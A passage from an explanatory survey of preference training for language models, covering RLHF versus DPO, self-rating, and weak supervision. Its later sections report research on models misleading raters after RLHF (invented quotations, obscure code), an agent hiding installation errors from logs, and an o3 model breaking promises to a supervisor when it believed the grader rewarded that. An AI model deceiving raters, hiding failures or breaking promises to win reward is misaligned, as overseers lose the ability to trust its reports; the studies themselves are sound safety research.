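Two-stage training is therefore not always better, because a limited reward model loses information that direct training could have used. In small experiments with a 774-million-parameter GPT-2 model, RLHF did better than DPO when the researchers restricted the policy and worse when they restricted the reward model. They see the same pattern in earlier work, where RLHF beat DPO in studies with good reward models but lost in the original 2023 DPO paper, where the reward model was weak.

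Shi and colleagues also support the claim about data with a proof. They construct a task in which the policy outputs two tokens and the reward for the first depends on only k of its d features. With n comparisons, the error of a suitable reward model shrinks in proportion to k log d / n, and that of DPO only in proportion to d / n. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, k log d is about 345, so the reward model needs roughly a third as many comparisons as DPO for the same error, ignoring constant factors.

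DPO loses this advantage because the policy must account for possible second tokens when it chooses the first. The resulting function depends on many features even though the reward depends on few. This is the mechanism Swamy and colleagues describe, and it gives their hypothesis a clear mathematical example. However, the example was designed to produce a difference, so it shows that reward models can be easier to learn but not how often they are. The difference can also appear with only two tokens, so two-word summaries would not necessarily remove it.

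### When good demonstrations are available

All of these studies test how best to use an existing set of comparisons. Developers who have good demonstrations must also decide whether further training is worthwhile. Sagtani and Garg (2026), in *Measuring the Marginal Value of Verifier-Based RL Beyond Supervised Fine-Tuning*, found a case where further training added almost nothing.

The researchers built a set of problems about failed AI training runs. The model reads the settings and logs of a run, identifies the fault and gives corrected settings. A program checks each part of the answer and awards a score from 0 to 1. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 1,200 correct answers, then used reinforcement learning to reward answers that scored well.

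| Training | Hard problems | Problems in unfamiliar forms |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.309 | 0.340 |
| Demonstrations | 0.828 | 0.855 |
| Demonstrations, then reinforcement learning | 0.830 | 0.858 |
| Reinforcement learning only | 0.325 | 0.370 |

On the types of problem chosen in advance for the main test, reinforcement learning after demonstrations added 0.22 points out of 100 on hard problems (95% confidence interval −0.06 to 0.51) and 0.33 on unfamiliar ones (0.02 to 0.68). The first gain could be due to chance, and the second interval barely excludes zero.

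The model trained on demonstrations could still improve, as it was 17 points short of a perfect score on the hard problems. But its mistakes had become consistent. On 95 of the 160 hard problems it had not fully solved, it got the same score on all three attempts. The reinforcement learning method compares eight answers to the same problem and favours those that score above the group's average. If all eight get the same score, none is above average, so there is nothing to select. Sagtani and Garg offer this as a likely explanation, though they have not tested it directly.

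Without demonstrations, reinforcement learning had the opposite problem: too few good answers to build on. The survey *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about online preference training, which mostly reshapes what a model can already do and is limited by the outputs the model produces.

The study doesn't contradict Swamy and colleagues, since it had no human comparisons and no learned reward model. Its demonstrations were perfect answers from the program that generated the problems, so the model couldn't do better than the demonstrator. The Reddit summaries were far from perfect, which left much more room for improvement. The reinforcement learning was also limited to a single run of 60 training steps, and longer training or a larger model might have gained more.

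In another experiment, using demonstrations to score outputs worked better than imitating them. Wang, Wong and Belkin (2025), in *RLSR*, had a model write eight answers to each prompt and rewarded those closest in meaning to a human-approved answer, as measured by a separate small model. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had a win rate of 26.3%, against 21.0% after ordinary imitation of the same 100,000 demonstrations. Imitation followed by similarity training reached 30.7%.

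The similarity model had been trained separately beforehand, so the policy could learn things from its scores that were not in the demonstrations. The method also needed more computing power, and the gains were uneven. With a different set of demonstrations, the same 7-billion-parameter model scored 65% on a programming test after imitation training, but 57% or 63% after similarity training, depending on which model measured the similarity. A program can be close in meaning to a correct one and still be wrong, so similarity scores are less reliable for code than for conversation.

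## Models that rate their own answers

In most of the cases so far, the rater was separate from the model being trained. A model can also score its own answers and train on the ones it scores highest. The rater then has the same knowledge as the model that produced the answers, so a better-informed rater can't explain any improvement.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly in 30% of its attempts. When it checks its answers, it accepts 80% of the correct ones and 40% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 attempts, it accepts 24 correct answers and 28 wrong ones, so 46% of the accepted answers are correct. If the model learns to imitate the accepted answers, it will be right 46% of the time instead of 30%. This training only makes the model more likely to give a correct answer that it could already give occasionally.

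Filtering multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by the ratio of the model's acceptance rate for correct answers to its acceptance rate for wrong ones, which is 2 here. A model gains nothing if it accepts correct and wrong answers equally often, or if it never produces a correct answer.

### How much a model's own scores are worth

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turned this gain into a measure. If J is the average quality of a set of answers, the generation-verification gap is

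gap = J(answers reweighted by the model's own scores) − J(all answers)

In the example, reweighting means dropping the rejected answers, and the gap is 16 points. Song and colleagues measured the gap before any further training, because training can raise test results for other reasons, such as teaching the model the required answer format.

The researchers drew 128 answers to each question from models trained to predict text but not to act as assistants. These models are now old, so the pattern matters more than the exact numbers. The table shows one family, Qwen-1.5, on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics. Each model scored its own answers from 1 to 10, and they kept the answers that scored at least 8. The relative gap is the gap as a share of the room for improvement, averaged over questions.

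| Parameters | Correct answers | Gap in points | Relative gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 11.3% | 0.0 | −0.1% |
| 1.8 billion | 32.8% | 1.0 | 3.1% |
| 4 billion | 50.2% | 2.1 | 6.9% |
| 7 billion | 53.2% | 1.8 | 5.5% |
| 14 billion | 63.9% | 1.7 | 8.0% |
| 32 billion | 70.3% | 1.8 | 8.4% |
| 72 billion | 74.6% | 2.5 | 15.0% |

The gap in points hardly grew beyond 4 billion parameters, but larger models had less room to improve, and their relative gap was mostly larger. Song and colleagues conclude that very small models can't improve themselves, though their figures are less clear-cut. When they scored answers by the probability that a model gave to the word "Correct", a half-billion-parameter model from the next Qwen generation gained 4.6 points with one cut-off and lost 6.6 with another.

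When one model scored another's answers, the gap was larger for more capable raters and smaller for more capable producers, probably because stronger models make subtler mistakes.

A task that is easy to check in principle can still be too hard for a particular model to check. Checking a completed Sudoku grid is much easier than filling one in, but all except a few of the largest models gained almost nothing from rating their own answers to four-by-four puzzles. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen-2 was right in 9% of its attempts and gained 17 points, while the 7-billion version gained none.

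On trivia questions, no model gained as much as 1 point. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either knows a fact or doesn't, so checking adds little. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) found a stage in between. They taught eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for an imaginary disease, and the models could confirm a fact before they could produce it. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash could also often recognise a real figure that they could not recall, such as a basketball score, when the event was older or less widely reported.

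Both results can be true. The gap exists only for facts that a model has seen often enough to recognise but not to recall, and a broad trivia test may contain few of them. Davidson and colleagues also supplied the wrong answers in their test, whereas a self-rating model has to reject its own mistakes, which are probably harder to spot. They also found that a model trained on a changed fact produced the new answer but accepted both the new and the old one as correct, which is another problem for self-rating.

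### What self-training can and cannot add

Training a model on its own output can't create information, for the same reason that a reward model can't contain more information about raters than their choices provide. *Self-Improvement in Language Models* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2024) argues that such training can still make a model's existing knowledge easier to use. This process, which the paper calls sharpening, shifts probability towards the answers that the model scores highest.

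The simplest score a model can give its own answer is the log-probability it assigns to the complete answer. A language model writes one token at a time, and choosing the likeliest token at each step can miss the most probable answer. Suppose the model begins with token A 60% of the time and token B 40%. After A, three continuations are equally likely, and after B there is only one. Choosing the likeliest token at each step leads to an answer with a probability of 20%, although the answer that begins with B has a probability of 40%. Drawing several complete answers and comparing their probabilities would reveal that the answer beginning with B is more probable.

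Huang and colleagues tried this with seven models and six tasks. Drawing 50 answers and keeping the most probable one often beat choosing the most likely token at each step. Fine-tuning on the selected answers also helped in the cases they tested.

The method depends on how often the model already produces its best answer. If that answer has a probability of one in a thousand, producing it once takes about a thousand draws. Huang and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, the number of samples needed grows at least in proportion to the average of 1/π(y* | x), where π(y* | x) is the probability the model gives to y*, its most probable answer to prompt x. Reinforcement learning that deliberately explores unusual answers can sometimes need fewer samples.

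Sharpening also makes a model more confident when it is wrong. If the score is the reference model's own log-probability and β is 1, the ideal RLHF policy squares every probability and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a question has two possible answers and the model gives the correct one 60% of the time. One round raises this to 69%, and three rounds raise it to 96% if each starts from the model the previous round produced. If the model gives the correct answer only 40% of the time, three rounds reduce it to 4%.

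Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, analyse repeated rounds with this score. They prove that a single round can fail if the starting model spreads its probability over too many answers, and that the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially over further rounds. But their proof counts a round as a failure only if the model gives its favourite answer a probability of one half or less, so a confidently wrong model would count as a success. The guarantee is about consistency, and it implies better answers only where the model's favourite answer is already good.

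### Self-rewarding, round by round

In the best-known early experiment, a model judged its own answers in words instead of by their probability. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model on 3,200 human demonstrations and 1,630 examples of how to score an answer out of 5.

In each self-rated round, the model wrote four answers to every new prompt and scored each answer three times. DPO then trained it to prefer the answer with the highest average score over the one with the lowest. The first round used 3,964 such pairs and the second used 6,942. GPT-4 judged all the results except agreement with human rankings.

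| Measure | Before self-rating | After round 1 | After round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with human rankings of answers | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Mathematics, coding and reasoning, out of 10 | 3.83 | 4.05 | 4.17 |
| Writing, humanities and other subjects, out of 10 | 8.55 | 8.79 | 9.10 |
| Answer length (starting length = 1) | 1.0 | 1.4 | 2.3 |

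The win rate doubled, but the answers also doubled in length, and AI judges tend to favour longer ones. The researchers also compared answers to 50 prompts without knowing which model had written them, and they too preferred those from later versions of the model. This makes it less likely that the higher win rate came from a quirk of GPT-4, though people can also favour longer answers.

The model became better at judging answers as well as writing them, which a lasting ratchet would need. But most of the improvement in judging came from human input. Before the model saw any examples of scoring, it agreed with human rankings 65.1% of the time. Training on examples that the researchers had filtered to match human rankings raised this to 78.7%, and the two self-rated rounds added only 3 percentage points.

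The model also had less visible outside help. Llama 2-Chat, which Meta had trained on over a million human comparisons, wrote the new prompts, and Claude 2 compared successive versions of the model to help decide when to stop each round of training.

*Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) later tested whether the gains would continue by repeating the method with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model while controlling answer length. The win rate over four rounds was 26.9%, 30.4%, 34.9% and 35.5%. Length therefore can't explain the whole effect, but progress had almost stopped by the fourth round. When the model also trained on comparisons of its own judgements, its win rate reached 39.4%.

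In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), a self-judging model's win rate fell from 21.8% to 16.9% in the third round. The researchers had reused the same prompts in every round and suspected that new ones would have helped.

### Are models better at judging or at producing?

Self-rating assumes that a model judges better than it produces. *The Generative AI Paradox* (2023) suggests that the opposite may be common. The researchers tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 13 language tasks. The models wrote an answer in one version of each task and chose the correct answer from a list in the other. Crowd workers also did the multiple-choice versions and judged whether the models' answers, and existing answers written by people, were correct. On 10 of the 13 tasks, at least one of the models beat people at writing but did worse than people at choosing.

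GPT-4 picked the correct summary of a news article every time when the alternatives were obviously wrong, but only 19% of the time when they were subtly wrong. Self-rating is probably closer to the second case, since all the candidates come from the same model and often contain similar mistakes.

The study compares models with people, so it doesn't show that any model judges worse than it writes. A model could be much better than people at writing and slightly worse at judging, yet still pick out its own best answers. The models tested are also several generations old.

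Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, found that models that give better answers are usually also better at judging other answers. They ranked 15 models on both abilities, using GPT-4o as the standard. The rank correlation was 0.84 on one set of prompts and 0.97 on a harder, more technical set.

Liu and colleagues got these figures after discarding more than half of the comparisons, because GPT-4o changed its choice when they swapped the order of the answers. Without this step, the correlation was much lower. A model that shared GPT-4o's preferences would also have had an advantage in both rankings.

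Even if the ability to do a task and the ability to judge it are highly correlated across models, each model can still be better at judging than at doing. But the correlation makes it harder to find a model that is weak at a task but good at judging it, which is what self-rating would most need.

### Why the gains run out

Song and colleagues ran repeated rounds on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, and it did not last longer in larger models.

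This may be because each round of filtering multiplies the odds of a correct answer by the ratio of two rates, how often the model accepts correct answers and how often it accepts wrong ones, and this ratio varies from question to question. If the model accepts correct answers twice as often as wrong ones, three rounds raise the share of correct answers from 30% to 77%, but if it accepts its usual wrong answer twice as often as the correct one, the share falls to 5%. In both cases the answers become more alike, which leaves later rounds less variation to select from.

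The experiment showed this loss of variety. As the rounds went on, the 7-billion-parameter model became more likely to be right in a single attempt, but less likely to be right at least once in many attempts. It had probably stopped producing some rare correct answers that it had rated too low.

Combining several scoring methods can delay this because they make different mistakes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen-2, one method gave a gap of 5.3 points and another gave 2.8. Keeping only the answers that passed both gave a gap of 7.7.

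### What outside information changes

A model whose answers already match its own judgement can improve further only if another source contradicts that judgement. Song and colleagues tested two such sources on the 7-billion-parameter model. When they used the known solutions to filter its answers, the answers no longer lost variety over the rounds. When they used the 72-billion-parameter model instead, variety still fell, because the larger model also accepted some wrong answers. Filtering the model's own answers for correctness was enough to stop it from settling on wrong ones, so the known solutions did not have to serve as demonstrations.

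*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) compared raters in reinforcement learning by training a 7-billion-parameter model to follow instructions such as length limits and banned words. A program can check these instructions exactly, but during training a rater instead went through a checklist for each prompt, and the reward was based on how many items it approved. The runs differ in length, so small differences in their results mean little.

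| Rater | Training steps | Instructions followed |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 0 | 73.9% |
| The model itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
| A fixed copy of the starting model | 200 | 73.8% |
| The model itself, with labelled examples and other safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| A separate 20-billion-parameter model | 200 | 82.4% |
| A separate 120-billion-parameter model | 200 | 84.0% |
| An exact program | 200 | 87.2% |

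Without safeguards, the model got worse. The same parameters produced both the answers and the ratings, so training could raise the reward just by making the model approve more answers. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse. Yuan and colleagues had avoided it by scoring all the answers before each round of training. Using a fixed copy of the model as the rater also prevents it, but the model didn't improve, so preventing collapse was not enough.

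The successful self-rating run included examples with known correct judgements. The model also trained on its own more confident judgements of recent answers, voted eight times on each checklist item, and was penalised for approving items in answers that had failed overall. The run gained 3 points, compared with 8.5 from using the 20-billion-parameter rater.

The checklists were also a source of outside information, because a stronger model, DeepSeek R1, had written them. When the starting model wrote them instead, training with the 20-billion-parameter rater reached only 75.1%. Training with the 120-billion-parameter rater still reached 81.0%, so weaker checklists did less harm when the rater was stronger.

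## Raters who cannot tell right answers from wrong ones

Models that rate their own answers often miss their mistakes. Human raters have the same problem when a task is too hard for them or they have too little time. If their choices are unreliable enough, preference-based training stops improving the model. If the same kinds of wrong answer keep fooling them, training can teach the model to produce more of those answers. The raters' approval then keeps rising, so developers may not notice the problem.

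### Training that stalls

Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025), in *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, tested what happens when both the demonstrations and the comparisons are unreliable. They used tasks with known answers, so they could measure the damage, and supervisors who often got those tasks wrong. For most of the study, the supervisors were small language models. They trained one on correct examples, and it then wrote demonstrations for new prompts, making many mistakes. They trained another to compare answers by picking the correct examples over worse answers from half-trained models. They then trained a larger model on the demonstrations and, using DPO, on the comparisons.

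| Task | Supervisor's parameters | Trained model's parameters | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 2 billion | 7 billion | Correct final answer |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 7 billion | 70 billion | Correct final answer |
| Database queries (BIRD) | 2 billion | 70 billion | Query returns the right result |
| Following instructions, refusing unsafe ones (SaferPaca) | 2 billion | 7 billion | GPT-4o's preference over a reference answer |

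After SFT, the larger model did better than its supervisor in all four settings, which researchers call weak-to-strong generalisation. The larger model had already learned a lot of mathematics and programming from predicting text, and even flawed demonstrations can show it what kind of answer to give. But it also picked up some of the supervisor's mistakes and did much worse than the same model trained on correct demonstrations.

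DPO added little or nothing, although it should have closed part of that gap. On mathematics with the smallest supervisor, accuracy fell with each round after the first. The last row of the table shows the method Ye and colleagues proposed instead.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| DPO adapted for noisy comparisons (cDPO) | 35.9% | 35.4% | 35.6% | 35.3% |
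| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

The researchers had used only the 15% of comparisons that the rater was most confident about. Accuracy after one round of DPO was 36% with this filter and 32% without it. When they replaced the small model with a rater that always chose the better answer, DPO did improve the policy, so the bad comparisons were at least part of the reason it had not done so before.

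Ye and colleagues trace the failure to the KL penalty. A weak penalty worked best with perfect comparisons, because the policy could move far from the SFT model and keep improving. When the comparisons were unreliable, a weak penalty led to over-optimisation, and only a narrow range of strong penalties gave any gain. But a penalty strong enough to prevent over-optimisation also kept the policy too close to the SFT model to correct the mistakes that model had learned from the supervisor.

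Random errors alone probably would not have this effect, since the simulation by Aouad and colleagues still showed gains with many such errors. A small model's errors are more consistent. If it misunderstands a type of problem, it may prefer the wrong answer every time that type comes up. Ye and colleagues tried three versions of DPO designed for noisy comparisons, and all three lost accuracy between the first and fourth rounds.

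### Using comparisons to repair the demonstrations

Iterative label refinement uses the same unreliable comparisons to decide which demonstrations to replace. The researchers split the demonstrations in half and train a model on each half. Each model then answers the prompts from the half it has not seen, because it would tend to repeat memorised mistakes on familiar prompts. The rater compares every new answer with the existing demonstration. Answers the rater prefers replace the existing demonstrations, starting with the rater's most confident choices, up to 15% of the demonstrations per round. The researchers then train a fresh copy of the base model on the revised set and repeat the process.

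A fresh copy does not inherit the previous model's errors, and no KL penalty limits how far it can move from that model. A wrong comparison also does limited damage, because it adds only one bad demonstration to the set. A demonstration stays in the set until another answer beats it, unlike in Meta's rejection sampling for Llama 2.

According to Ye and colleagues, the demonstrations will improve as long as the rater picks the better answer more than half the time, but this also depends on how often the new answer is the better one. In 100 pairs with exactly one right answer each, the new answer might be right in 60. A rater who is correct 55% of the time would then accept 33 of those 60 and wrongly accept 18 of the other 40, for a net gain of 15 correct demonstrations. If the new answer is right in only 40 of the pairs, the same rater accepts 22 right answers and 27 wrong ones, for a net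 loss of 5. The method therefore relies on weak-to-strong generalisation to produce answers that are better than the demonstrations. This becomes harder as the demonstrations improve, which may be why accuracy on the mathematics task stopped rising after the third round.

The comparisons were still necessary, because performance fell on every task when the researchers replaced demonstrations with new answers without asking the rater. The benefit also did not come simply from splitting the data or from comparing new answers with old demonstrations. Ye and colleagues added each of these features to DPO, and fourth-round accuracy was 33.4% and 34.8%.

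They also ran a version with people, using a 70-billion-parameter model. Online workers wrote 1,000 demonstrations, taking one to two minutes on each, and spent 30 to 60 seconds on each comparison. Over two rounds, label refinement improved the model quickly. DPO improved it slowly, and with a weaker penalty the model improved at first and then levelled off. One worker had explained a random forest, a machine learning method, as a natural forest missing from maps. Another worker replaced this with the model's correct explanation.

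This pattern looked most like the simulations with bad demonstrations and good comparisons. People in a hurry wrote poor answers but could still recognise better ones, which the ratchet requires. The human study therefore supports label refinement for raters who judge better than they write, but provides little evidence about raters who cannot judge. Ye and colleagues also tested only DPO. Training a separate reward model usually works better on the same comparisons, but they did not check whether it would also work better when the comparisons are bad.

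### Approval without improvement

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) reports that ordinary RLHF made a model's wrong answers more convincing without making more of its answers right. Other researchers later reported major bugs in the study's code, so its figures may be unreliable.

The study had two tasks. In the reading task, QuALITY, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, APPS, it wrote Python programs for difficult problems, and a program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, an average of 34 tests. The study trained both 7-billion-parameter models with supervised fine-tuning and then PPO.

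Wen and colleagues hired 35 freelancers for the reading task, all native English speakers and mostly teachers, writers, editors or students. The freelancers had three minutes per question and could consult the passage. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering judged the programs, with ten minutes per program, and could write tests and run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after RLHF. The researchers dropped careless raters during a trial phase.

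The raters in the study only measured the results, and the training rewards came from other sources. For the reading task, one reward model learned from 38,716 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors choose between two chatbots' answers. Another learned from earlier human judgements of answers and arguments on the same task. There were too few human ratings of programs to train a reward model, so a program received the reward if it passed the two simplest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because raters in a pilot study had mostly relied on a few simple tests of their own.

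Correctness hardly changed in any of the three cases, but raters approved more answers:

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, task-specific | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two simplest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

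The last column is the false positive rate, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF. With the task-specific reward, raters were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than random guessing. Their error rate also rose by much more than their approval did. If correctness stayed the same, they had also begun to reject more right answers.

Raters' approval can rise even when a model gets no better at its task. Suppose a model writes 100 programs, of which 50 are correct both before and after training. Raters accept 40 of the correct ones each time. Before training they also accept 30% of the wrong ones, or 15, so their approval rate is 55%. After training they accept 48% of the wrong ones, or 24, and approval rises to 64%. The share of approved programs that are correct falls from 73% to 63%. If developers trained the model again on the approved programs, a larger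 share of that data would be wrong than before.

Training can favour wrong answers that pass for right because they earn the same reward as right ones. Making a wrong program pass two simple tests may be easier for a small model than solving a hard problem. This is the case in the earlier arithmetic where quality had little room to grow but persuasiveness had more.

Wen and colleagues found that before RLHF, the model in the reading task sometimes argued for one answer and then drifted into defending the other, which exposed its mistakes. After RLHF, its arguments were more consistent, and it invented more convincing evidence. In one case, it supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with a made-up quotation full of statistics.

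The programs became harder to read, with fewer separate functions and more complicated logic. In one case, both models wrote a wrong program. The earlier model's program passed 58% of the official tests, but its clear structure let raters see that it had missed a condition. The later model's program passed only 33%, but raters could not follow it and accepted it after it passed the three tests they wrote.

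### Time pressure, the reward and a disputed result

Raters had the same time limits for both models, so time pressure cannot by itself explain why their errors increased after RLHF. They also put in at least as much effort after RLHF, using the full three minutes on reading questions for both models and slightly longer on programs (558 seconds, against 540 before). Error rates rose for 71% to 90% of raters, depending on the task and reward, so the increase was not due to a few gullible people.

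The time limits may still have been necessary for the effect. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, which would take most people around 15 minutes to read. Raters had three minutes, so they had to rely on the model's argument and whatever they could check quickly. Wen and colleagues did not test raters without a time limit, so their study cannot show how much of the effect would remain if raters could read everything. However, the effect occurred even though the task-specific reward model had learned from people who judged without a time limit.

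Reinforcement learning did less to make answers misleading when the reward was accurate. In a separate test on 160 of the 250 questions for each task, the researchers rewarded the model only for correct answers. Correctness improved, approval rose slightly or fell, and the false positive rate rose much less.

Another objection is that the programming reward checked only two simple tests, so the model may have learned to exploit a weak test suite and fooled people as a side effect. Wen and colleagues answer that the reward agreed with raters almost as well as raters agreed with one another (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63). That makes it a reasonable stand-in for a hurried programmer, but developers with better tests would not have to use such a crude check.

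Chandna, Fluri and Carroll raise the most serious challenge in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They reviewed the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training setup unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit, and may account for much of the result. They corrected the problems in one experiment, reran it and found no evidence for the original claims. This does not disprove the other experiments, but there is little reason to rely on the effect sizes in the table until someone repeats the whole study.

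In the same article, they accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback gives a model an incentive to mislead people. The copied summaries from 2019 and the simulated robot hand support that claim without relying on the disputed code, but the researchers easily noticed the trick in both cases. Wen and colleagues had tried to show that a model can learn mistakes that careful people miss even when looking for them, which is harder to establish.

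### Raters who see only part of what happened

The robot hand fooled raters because the video left out information they needed. Raters may have the same problem when a software agent runs many commands and they see only a log. In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed the general case of what RLHF learns from raters who see only part of what happened. In their model, the rater infers what probably happened from the visible evidence and tends to choose the attempt that seems more valuable on that basis. RLHF then maximises how valuable the attempts look instead of how valuable they are.

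Let G be the true value of an attempt and G_obs the value that the rater expects after seeing the evidence. The rater can be wrong in two directions:

overestimation = max(0, G_obs − G)

underestimation = max(0, G − G_obs)

Averaged over everything a policy does,

judged value = true value + overestimation − underestimation

Lang and colleagues use these quantities to define two ways in which a policy can go wrong compared with a reference policy, such as the best one available:

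- **Deceptive inflation:** the policy causes more overestimation and has a higher judged value.
- **Overjustification:** the policy causes less underestimation but has a lower true value.

Deceptive inflation means making bad work look good, whether or not the model intends to. Overjustification means putting too much effort into giving the rater accurate information. Lang and colleagues compare it to a doctoral student who spends an entire weekly meeting proving how much work they did, leaving no time to discuss what to do next.

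Lang and colleagues prove that if the policy RLHF selects is not truly the best, and the truly best policy does not also have the highest judged value, then the selected policy must show deceptive inflation, overjustification, or both. The selected policy has a higher judged value than the best policy but a lower true value, so by the equation for judged value, its overestimation must be higher or its underestimation must be lower. Higher overestimation together with a higher judged value is deceptive inflation, and lower underestimation together with a lower true value is overjustification. The theorem assumes that the same events always produce the same evidence. Lang and colleagues argue that the problem also affects DPO, because DPO fits the same mistaken choices.

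In one of their examples, an agent has installed a graphics driver, worth 1 point, and can now try to install a program called CUDA, worth another 10. The attempt succeeds 20% of the time. A failed attempt loses 5 points, and hiding the failure loses 1 more because the user would want to know about it. The agent can stop after the driver, try the installation normally, or try it with a command that keeps error messages out of the log. If the log shows only the driver installation, the rater cannot tell whether the agent stopped or hid a failure.

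A trusting rater might put the chance of a hidden failure at 10%. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so this rater values such a log at 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4. A suspicious rater who puts the chance at 90% values it at −4.4. The average values of the three plans are then:

| Plan | True value | Trusting rater | Suspicious rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1.0 | 0.4 | −4.4 |
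| Try, and log any errors | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |
| Try, and hide any errors | −1.8 | 2.5 | −1.3 |

The best plan is to stop. With the trusting rater, RLHF teaches the agent to hide errors (deceptive inflation). With the suspicious rater, it teaches the agent to attempt an installation that will probably fail (overjustification), because stopping looks like a cover-up. No level of suspicion leads to the right plan in this example, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping. A hidden failure produces the same log as stopping, and the installation might visibly succeed.

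Lang and colleagues simulated this example with various penalties and levels of suspicion, and the agent's behaviour changed exactly where the theory predicted. The simulated raters followed the theory's assumptions, so the result confirms the mathematics more than it tests how people behave. The theory also treats the rater's beliefs as fixed during training. A rater who knew the agent's policy exactly and reasoned perfectly would judge its average value correctly, but Lang and colleagues consider such a rater unrealistic.

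### Working out what the rater believed

If developers know what a rater believed, they may be able to correct for it. Lang and colleagues tried this in four simulated cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. Training that accounted for the rater's beliefs found the best policy in three of them. The researchers attributed one of these successes to luck, because the ratings did not contain enough information to guarantee it.

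Sometimes the missing information cannot be recovered. In the CUDA example, a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was hiding errors, so we can infer only an average value for those two outcomes from the ratings. The ratings could come from a rater who dislikes hidden errors or from one who is delighted whenever an installation succeeds with its errors hidden. Training on the second interpretation would teach the agent to hide errors.

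In practice, nobody can list a rater's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, propose describing beliefs by a smaller set of features the rater cares about. The true value of an attempt is the sum of its features, each multiplied by how much the rater values it. The rater's score uses the same values, but applies them to the features the rater believes are present.

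For the robot hand, suppose the features are "the hand grasped the ball" and "the hand is in front of the ball". A rater gives a clip 1 point because they believe the hand grasped the ball, when it was only in front. Ordinary training would credit the point to being in front of the ball. If developers know what the rater believed, they can credit the point to grasping instead, and the clip, which shows no grasp, then scores 0.

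With enough ratings, this becomes a set of linear equations whose unknowns are the values of the features. The equations have a single solution only if the rater's beliefs vary enough. For example, if a rater always believes that a program is either both correct and secure or neither, the ratings show how much the rater values the two together but not separately. Lang and Forré show that developers do not need an exact model of the rater's beliefs, provided their model is broad enough to represent the true one. They suggest that large AI models might supply such a model, since they already represent many human concepts internally. The paper is theoretical and only outlines this suggestion. Much of the difficulty would also remain in another form, because developers would need to know when the rater was mistaken and what the rater had believed instead.

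### Models that learn what their grader wants

A model can pick up its raters' mistakes without knowing anything about the raters, because training reinforces whatever they approve. But a more capable model may also come to reason about who or what is grading it. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes the grader rewards. The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, found that this tendency grew during one of OpenAI's training runs.

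Reward-seeking is hard to detect when the grader and the developer want the same thing, because a reward-seeking model and an obedient one then behave alike. The researchers therefore gave models false beliefs that set the two against each other. Stating these beliefs in the prompt would not work well, since a model might disbelieve them or recognise a test. Instead, they fine-tuned the model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. In one set, the grader prefers double quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership prefers single ones. A second copy of the model trained on documents with the preferences reversed. The measure is

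gap = share of code with double quotes when the grader prefers them − share when leadership prefers them

A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The documents described what each party wanted but never how a model behaved, so the model could not have copied the behaviour from them.

The researchers applied this to four saved versions of the reasoning model o3, from a capabilities training run with no safety training. They tested three coding-style choices on 14 sets of tasks. On average, later versions favored the grader's preference more, whether the documents set it against that of OpenAI's leadership, the users or a fictional European law. When the documents set two of these other parties against each other, the gap between the two changed much less. If later versions had only been better at absorbing documents, all the gaps should have grown. The trend was clear on two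 of the four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

Another test measured the model's honesty. To finish a coding task, the model needed a file-editing tool, but it first had to promise a supervisor not to use it. The documents said either that the grader rewarded finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, or that the grader rewarded honesty and the leadership wanted the task finished. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

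| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing the task | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

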